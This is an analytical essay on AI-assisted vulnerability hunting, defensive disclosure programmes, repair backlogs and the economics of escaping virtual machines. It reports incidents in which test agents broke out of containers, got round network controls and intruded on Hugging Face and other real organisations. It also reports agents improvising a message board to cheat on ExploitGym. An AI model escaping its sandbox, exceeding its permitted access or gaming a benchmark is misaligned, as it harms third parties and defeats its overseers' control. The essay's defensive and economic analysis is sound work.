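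Ozment and Schechter objected in *Milk or Wine* that this database didn't reliably record when a flaw had entered a program. They instead used OpenBSD's code history to track the flaws already present in a version from May 1998. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 in the second half. Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end. They had counted 87 found flaws, so about 42 would have remained.

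The decline was slow. Half of the old flaws that people reported had gone unreported for at least 2.6 years. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* had predicted a faster decline from a smaller data set. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may reflect a loss of interest. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, but recent developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

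Ozment and Schechter have the better evidence because they dated each flaw from the code itself. But they deliberately chose a project known for its attention to security, so their result may not apply to Linux or QEMU.

Automated search strengthens the case for defenders to look for flaws. When many people run similar models on the same code, *r* is probably far above RAND's figure, and somebody else will soon find a flaw that a defender leaves alone. Searching before release avoids Rescorla's objection altogether, because a fix can't expose anyone when nobody is running the code yet.

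However, the supply of flaws depends on who is looking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The older model had therefore found at most 27, or about 9% of the two models' combined total, in a browser that had probably changed little in two releases. (Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from the older model, so Mozilla presumably classed most of those as ordinary bugs or fixed them in other versions.)

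In the same way, the 67.6% for OpenBSD is a share of the flaws people could find with 2005 methods. In 1998, OpenBSD's developers added the feature containing the 27-year-old flaw, so reviewers missed the flaw for nearly all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterwards.

### How many flaws defenders have to fix

Let *s* be the share of findable flaws that defenders have fixed. Suppose that an attacker has independently found *k* flaws, any one of which would be enough for an escape. Defenders have fixed all of them with probability s^k, so the attacker still has at least one with probability:

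**1 − s^k**

| Share fixed | Attacker holds 1 flaw | 5 flaws | 10 flaws | 50 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

Fixing 90% of flaws stops most attackers who have only one, but an attacker with ten still has about a two in three chance of having a usable flaw. To cut that chance to one in ten, defenders have to fix about 99% of flaws, or about 99.8% if the attacker has 50. Cheap search mainly raises *k*, the number of flaws an attacker has, so halving the number of flaws in a program does very little to stop a well-funded attacker.

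Defenders do much better if an escape needs two flaws, because fixing either one breaks the chain. If they have fixed 90% of flaws, only 1% of two-flaw chains still work. An attacker who had ten separate chains has about a 10% chance that at least one still works, compared with 65% for an attacker who had ten flaws that each allowed an escape alone. Defensive search therefore helps more on a boundary with several layers.

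New code lowers *s* again. Suppose defenders have fixed 99 of 100 findable flaws, and the next release adds ten more that nobody has looked for. The share fixed falls from 99% to 90%, and the chance that the attacker with ten flaws has at least one unfixed flaw rises from 10% to 65%. An attacker who searches only the new code will do even better.

Defenders can limit the damage by searching each change before they accept it, which involves far less code than searching the whole program. In DARPA's final, 32 of the 48 scored challenges gave systems a specific change to examine, according to Zhang and colleagues. The changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while the largest whole program had 4.9 million lines. Searching changes one at a time would still miss some flaws that, like Vghost, arise from a combination of changes.

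A better model can lower *s* much further than a new release does. If current models can find 100 flaws in a hypervisor and defenders have fixed 99, a new model that can find 300 lowers *s* from 99% to 33%. An attacker who gets that model first and finds five of the 300 has a better than 99% chance of having at least one that defenders haven't fixed.

The formula also assumes that the flaws the attacker finds are a random sample. The true chance is lower if both sides use the same model, and closer to the formula's result if the attacker has an unusual method or a private model.

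### Flaws found, confirmed and fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. About 50 partner organisations used the model on their own software and found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large part of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check what the partners have fixed. They can measure only Anthropic's separate search of open-source software, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

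The May figures for that search come from Anthropic's first progress report and from the dashboard as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
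| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Fixed, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers have fixed 12% of reports but only 1.7% of candidates, up from under 1% of candidates in April. The share of reports is a fairer measure of repairs, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or suspicion that the model produced, before anyone checked it. Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

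VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. According to KIberblick, the counts differ because VulnCheck included only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. By the dashboard's measure, fixes rose by 208 over the same two months. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral, but the larger number is the better measure of how many flaws are gone.

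Even the larger number is low. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May. If all 629 fixes were for those, 61% of the reports would still be open more than five months later. The real backlog is smaller by an unknown amount, because some reports are duplicates, maintainers decline to fix others, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release unannounced.

Very few of the published flaws concern isolation boundaries. Anthropic lists about 95 public CVE records, 13 of them for a single cryptography library, wolfSSL. Only two are for software that runs virtual machines or containers: a high-severity memory error in Firecracker and a medium-severity flaw in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker. Two others are Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user take control of the machine, which matters to anyone relying on containers. The list leaves out flaws still under embargo,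 so more may follow.

OpenAI and Trail of Bits began a similar programme, Patch the Planet, in June. The engineers check the models' findings and try to send maintainers a finished fix. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week, with 64 proposed code changes and 51 written reports. Maintainers had already accepted 37 of the changes, according to thenote.app's *Introducing Patch the Planet*, though some of these only added tests.

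The August test in which an agent escaped from a virtual machine was also part of Patch the Planet. In the last round, the agent worked with seven flaws in KVM, QEMU and libslirp. By the time Trail of Bits published the results, developers had fixed three, and the other four were reported but still open. That fix rate is better than Glasswing's 12%, but seven flaws are too few for a serious comparison.

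Google has run defensive searches for much longer through OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs. DARPA's organisers built all the challenges in their final on OSS-Fuzz. But fuzzing leaves plenty of bugs for language models to find. Mythos Preview found some even in FFmpeg, which is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world.

### Why repairs lag behind

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" in its process. The outside firms have yet to review 31,590 of the 37,966 candidates. If each took the hypothetical researcher a day, at $800, the reviews would cost about $25 million, whereas an attacker with the same list could stop at the first flaw they could use.

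Confirmed reports then go to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. In the first months, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and recorded about 23 fixes a week. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to resolve all 4,458 open reports, even if no more arrived. This estimate is pessimistic because not every report needs a fix and many are recent.

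Anthropic has also passed some of the checking on to maintainers. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up for them. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out without an outside firm's review. A project with a good test system may prefer this because it gets the reports sooner, but its maintainers still have to work out which ones are real.

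curl, a program for transferring data that runs on a huge number of devices, shows how much that can involve. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview in May and ended up with one low-severity vulnerability. Of 34 later reports from OSS Scanner, VulnCheck counts 19 that curl rejected as vulnerabilities, six that it confirmed as low severity and nine that it had not yet assessed. So only 24% of the assessed reports held up, compared with the 94.2% that Anthropic's reviewers confirmed.

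Much of that gap comes from different definitions. The outside firms decide whether a bug is real, and their rate includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers won't fix, while Stenberg decides whether a bug endangers curl's users. People have also examined curl's code unusually closely, so it may have fewer serious flaws left than most projects. In October, curl began requiring people to report suspected low- or medium-severity flaws in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports.

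Models also overstate the severity of their findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model far more often in April, but they don't have to deal with the consequences of a rating. A list that marks nine in ten flaws as urgent does little to help a maintainer with limited time decide which report to open first.

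Duplicate reports also take up maintainers' time. VulnCheck counted two in Anthropic's ledger in September and over 1,600 in November. The jump probably reflects late bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. Even so, the total is about a third of the number of reports sent. Garrity found 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In one of these cases, according to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report. These collisions suggest that a fix often removes a flaw that somebody else would have found.

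Repairs go much faster when the owner of the code runs the search. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its Firefox vulnerabilities. Companies using an Anthropic product to scan their own code fixed over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to not having to go through volunteer maintainers. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), although an "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in a widely used program.

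Checking findings carefully before reporting them may also help get them fixed. KIberblick's publisher runs its own small search. It reported 120 findings to 15 projects after checking each one, and it says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. It averaged eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. The publisher may have chosen more responsive projects, though, and nobody else has verified its figure.

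In August, Anthropic put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security (TNW, 2026). The fund will give grants for repairs, automated scanning and patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of flaw. Credits pay for model use, but the shortage is of reviewers and maintainers, so the fund will help mostly to the extent that models can make the repairs. DARPA's finalists repaired 43 planted flaws without human help, but their fixes only had to pass the organisers' tests. A kernel fix also needs a developer who is willing to maintain it for years.

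Maintainers may soon have less time to fix serious flaws before the details are published. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for such flaws in January 2027, instead of the usual 90 days. A team that starts immediately and takes the average two weeks will finish in time. If a project leaves the report unread for a month, attackers could have the details before a fix is available.

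### Will defenders come out ahead?

Carlini and colleagues think that language models will eventually benefit defenders more than attackers, though attackers may gain in the short term. They cite the precedent of fuzzing, where the first large-scale tools helped attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. They expect the same of language models, because defenders will use them more efficiently and fix flaws before new code ships.

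Fuzzing is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. Fuzzers only produce crashes, while models can also write exploits, so attackers gain more from models than they did from fuzzers. Defenders also gain more, because models can write fixes, but a fix helps only after maintainers accept it and system owners install it.

Some doubt that the defensive programmes have achieved much so far. In June, Schneier (2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*) welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its data. VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, and suggests that the flaws may not be very useful to them. That is possible, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws first.

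A more lasting objection is that the search never ends. Rescorla cites a theoretical argument by Anderson that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, because finding one is easier than finding them all. Developers keep adding code, and each stronger model makes more of the old flaws findable. Defenders can stay ahead only if they get each new model early and can repair flaws about as fast as it finds them. Glasswing gave defenders early access for a few months, but its open-source search has found flaws far faster than they have been repaired.

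How secure defenders can make an isolation boundary depends on how much code there is and who is responsible for it. Firecracker is small, changes in few places and belongs to Amazon, which can afford to search every change and could plausibly fix nearly all the flaws that current models can find. The Linux kernel is enormous and changes constantly, and even its fixes can add flaws. One such fix introduced the flaw behind November's AMD escape. Even if Amazon removed every flaw from Firecracker, a guest might still get out through the kernel underneath.

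## Cheaper ways round a boundary, and who would pay for an escape

An attacker can also bypass Firecracker and the kernel by logging in with a stolen password. Economists call this kind of switch substitution. Several routes usually lead to the same data, and a sensible attacker takes the one with the lowest c/p, the average cost of a success. A fall in the cost of an escape therefore makes no difference until the escape is cheaper than every other route.

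Suppose a criminal can trick a firm's help desk into resetting an administrator's password. Each call costs $300 and one in ten works, so a success costs $3,000 on average. An escape from the firm's hypervisor costs $100,000. If agents cut the cost of an escape to $10,000, the criminal keeps making calls. If they cut it to $2,000, the criminal switches to escapes, but the cost of attacking the firm falls by only a third, even though the cost of an escape falls by 98%.

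Cheaper escapes matter most to owners who have already closed the easier routes. If a firm's help desk is hard to fool, a successful call might cost an attacker $50,000. If the price of an escape then falls from $100,000 to $10,000, the attacker can switch from the call to the escape and spend 80% less.

Few of the cloud break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit. SecurityWeek reports that 6% did, while 23% began with a deceptive phone call, 17% with a compromised supplier and 16% with stolen credentials. These figures don't measure how often intruders break out of an isolation boundary, which normally happens later in an attack.

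### What the models got through in July 2026

In July 2026, agents running two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, with their safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 flaws. The agents worked in containers that ran inside virtual machines.

OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents independently broke out of their container and gained full control of the virtual machine around it. Controls outside the virtual machine still blocked them from reaching the internet. The second agent got past those controls through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents had reached the internet through that service a day earlier, so the container escape may not have been necessary.

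Much of the rest depended on credentials that people had left exposed. One agent found 14 in a public dataset. Using these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, agents ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, the programs that process its datasets. They went from one worker to administrator control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

OpenAI describes no break of a hypervisor. The agents also took over a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company, which confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The virtual machine boundary was in place throughout, and the agents went round it. OpenAI then required a microVM for all work of this kind. This should make the container escape much harder to repeat, but it would not have closed the route through the package service. OpenAI also removed that service from the environment.

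In a separate episode on 19 July, agents did use an ordinary n-day escape. They noticed that a machine had a recently published Linux flaw, adapted the public exploit, broke out of a container and took control of its host. The container tests had measured this skill in a laboratory a few months earlier.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models crossed no isolation boundary, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them with internet access. Axios corrected its article, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to state that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

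The models used weak passwords and services that required no login. One scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Agents can evidently try the easy routes cheaply too. If AI cuts the cost of finding a weak password as fast as the cost of an escape, attackers have no reason to switch to escapes.

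The third case is SharedRoot, a flaw that let Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork escape its virtual machine on a Mac. The researchers used a known Linux flaw to gain full control of the guest. The guest also had a writable link to the Mac's entire file system, which only the guest's administrator was supposed to use. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that, with administrator rights, the agent could read and change whatever the Mac's user could. The hypervisor worked as designed, so this too was a bypass, made possible by the configuration.

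Accomplish AI, which found SharedRoot, estimated that the flaw exposed about 500,000 users. Anthropic issued no direct fix, but the next version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that people who run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten the settings. One recommended change is to share only the folders a user has connected, which takes very little work compared with strengthening a hypervisor.

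Vercel made the same point when it announced its contest, saying that agents "only need one network path the security model failed to account for". The flaw AIR found in Vercel's firewall in October fits this description, since it let data out without breaking the microVM. Smalley said AIR had seen no sign of anyone using the flaw but could not rule that out.

The agents in these cases had easier routes than attacking the hypervisor, so they barely tested it, and the cases don't show that virtual machines are strong. PwnEscape came out of a contest that paid only for breaking Vercel's boundaries, so a stolen password would have earned nothing. An operator who closes every network path and removes every stray credential puts an agent in much the same position as the contestants, because the easier routes are gone.

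### Break-ins that ended at the hypervisor

Criminals have good reason to want control of a hypervisor, because one host may run dozens of a firm's servers. Whoever controls the host can encrypt them all at once, from a layer below the security software inside each guest. According to Mandiant, the groups behind the Akira and Qilin ransomware were among those that attacked virtual machine management software in 2025.

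Attackers often reach the hypervisor without an escape. Paganini (2025) reports in *Scattered Spider targets VMware ESXi in using social engineering* that the group took over VMware hosts at retailers, airlines and transport companies in 2025, mainly by phoning help desks. From there it worked its way to the management software and launched ransomware from the hypervisor. Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) describes the same route. An escape gives an attacker one host, whereas the management software can control all of them, so phoning a help desk may be better than an escape as well as cheaper.

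Real attackers also use escapes. In December 2025, the security company Huntress stopped an intruder who had deployed a toolkit for escaping from VMware ESXi. Huntress' *The Great VM Escape* concludes that the intruder probably came in through a remote-access gateway and then used a compromised administrator account. Presumably that account did not control the hypervisors, or the escape would have been unnecessary.

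The toolkit covered 155 builds of ESXi. Huntress found signs that a well-resourced developer, probably in a Chinese-speaking region, had built it more than a year before VMware disclosed the flaws in March 2025. Someone was still using it nine months after the fixes came out, which would be almost two years after it was built. Supporting 155 builds must have taken a lot of repetitive work, which agents could now do much more cheaply.

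Huntress thinks the intrusion could have ended in ransomware. In early 2026, the American agency CISA confirmed that ransomware groups were using one of the ESXi flaws Huntress links to the toolkit, according to Help Net Security's *CISA confirms exploitation of VMware ESXi flaw by ransomware attackers*. So at least some criminals already find an escape worth using once someone else has paid to develop it.

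### Who gains from a lower price

States gain the least from a fall in price alone, because they could already afford escapes. If exploits get cheaper, a government that would pay a broker $300,000 for one can buy more, or use them on less important targets. It may also lose some of its secret exploits as defenders run the same searches. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that groups backed by China, North Korea and Russia already use AI to research flaws.

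For a criminal group, a lower price can make escapes worthwhile for the first time. An exploit costs a lot to develop but little to reuse, while a help-desk trick costs about the same for every victim. Let *F* be the cost of developing the exploit, *m* the cost of using it on one victim and *h* the cost of the best alternative per victim. The exploit is the cheaper choice once the number of victims exceeds:

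**F ÷ (h − m)**

If the alternative is the $3,000 help-desk trick, and using the exploit costs $500 per victim, mostly to buy access to a guest, then the exploit saves the group $2,500 per victim. A group that spends $100,000 developing the exploit needs more than 40 victims to come out ahead. If development costs $10,000, it needs more than four. Few groups could attack 40 suitable firms before the vendor fixed the flaw and the firms installed the fix, but many could attack five.

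The $500 is plausible because access is already for sale. SANS, a security training organisation, reports from Mandiant's data that earlier compromises accounted for 30% of the ways attackers got in, twice the previous year's share. In these cases one group breaks in and hands the access to another. A group that buys access to a guest and rents or builds a cheap escape needs little expertise of its own.

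Lower prices also weaken the assumption that attackers save escapes for valuable targets. If replacing a discovered exploit costs $2,000 instead of $100,000, attackers risk less by using one, and a firm with nothing worth $100,000 can no longer count on them to leave it alone.

Unlike both groups, an AI agent inside a sandbox doesn't need to break in, and its operator pays for its tokens. It can still switch routes. OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in the package service. When the intended route had little or no chance of success, agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They were also more likely to use the board when they had a larger reasoning budget.

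Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are "also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal". An operator can't deter such an agent by making escape expensive, as it could a criminal, but it can cap the agent's budget and remove the paths.

### Criminals and exploits that AI built

In May 2026, Google announced the first attacker it had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this.

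The exploit got past the second step of a login in a popular open-source administration tool rather than breaking a sandbox, according to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*. Substitution predicts this, since getting past a login can directly give an attacker an administrator's powers. In August, the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports.

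There appears to be no public case yet of criminals using an AI-built escape from a virtual machine. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because victims seldom detect escapes and an exploit doesn't show who or what wrote it. The Huntress toolkit was discovered during an intrusion that reached a monitored Windows server.

### Who can get a capable model

Developers try to keep the strongest hacking models away from criminals by limiting who can use them. An unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems within days of the model's limited release in April, and Anthropic was investigating the report (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Restricting release does not protect the developer either, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

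Models on general sale have filters that block requests for attacks. Anthropic says its filters would have stopped the behaviour in all three of its incidents. In OpenAI's early experiments, the instructions and software supplied with its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to under 1% of the level in testing. Such measures do a lot to restrain an agent that strays during ordinary work, but a criminal can choose a model without them.

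Filters can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, commercial models would not process records of the intrusion because those records contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it privately.

The same freedom helps attackers. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor use, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The remaining protection, that open-weight models are less capable, is temporary.

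| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models from January to September 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The AISI figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the latest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, likewise found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is higher than AISI's, but this doesn't prove that the lag has grown, because the two used different tests and models.

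If a lag of six to seven months also holds for escapes, an open-weight model could match the August escape from an ordinary virtual machine by February or March 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jump that closed models made in April.

Open-weight models may be cheaper once they catch up. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, and AISI notes that actual computing costs may differ.

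Z.ai seems to have restricted its next model, GLM-5.3, only briefly. In August, it offered the model only to selected security partners, but by October, Epoch AI was listing it as the leading open-weight model. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In April, Mythos Preview's two published Linux exploits cost up to $1,000 and $2,000. The targets differ too much for a strict comparison, but within about six months a model that anyone can run was writing exploits from fixes at a similar price.

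### Cheaper attacks of the same kind

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* is the most useful sceptical reading of the July incidents. It argues that exposed credentials and zero-days are a familiar attack chain, and that AI is compressing the economics of attacks, "not rewriting their physics". It also raises the possibility that OpenAI's first disclosure was marketing for the model's abilities. That suspicion was reasonable in July but is harder to maintain now, because Hugging Face had described the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI later brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate the key findings.

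OpenAI accepts that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The incidents support this, because every step was of a kind that human intruders already use. But many isolation boundaries have protected systems partly by being expensive to break, so they offer less protection when the price falls, even if the method stays the same.

The Storm Center's numbers have aged less well. It put the strongest models' success on benchmarks such as ExploitGym and CyberGym at roughly 10–20%. That was about right for the first ExploitGym results, in which Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws within two hours. In August, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gave these newer figures:

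| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 83.8% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 78.0% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six hours (developing exploits) | 247 tasks, or 28% | 130 tasks, or 14% |

On CyberGym, the current figure is at least four times the old one. On ExploitGym, the best result is now above the range, although part of the gain comes from allowing six hours instead of two. The open-weight model scores slightly higher than the closed one at finding flaws but still much lower at exploiting them, and an escape requires both.

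A single success rate also understates what an attacker with many attempts can do. Across all of OpenAI's internal tests, models produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 78%. Some of those attempts had far larger budgets than customers can buy, and some of the answers may have been copied, since the agents often tried to cheat. ExploitGym's creators also think some of its tasks are impossible, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100%.
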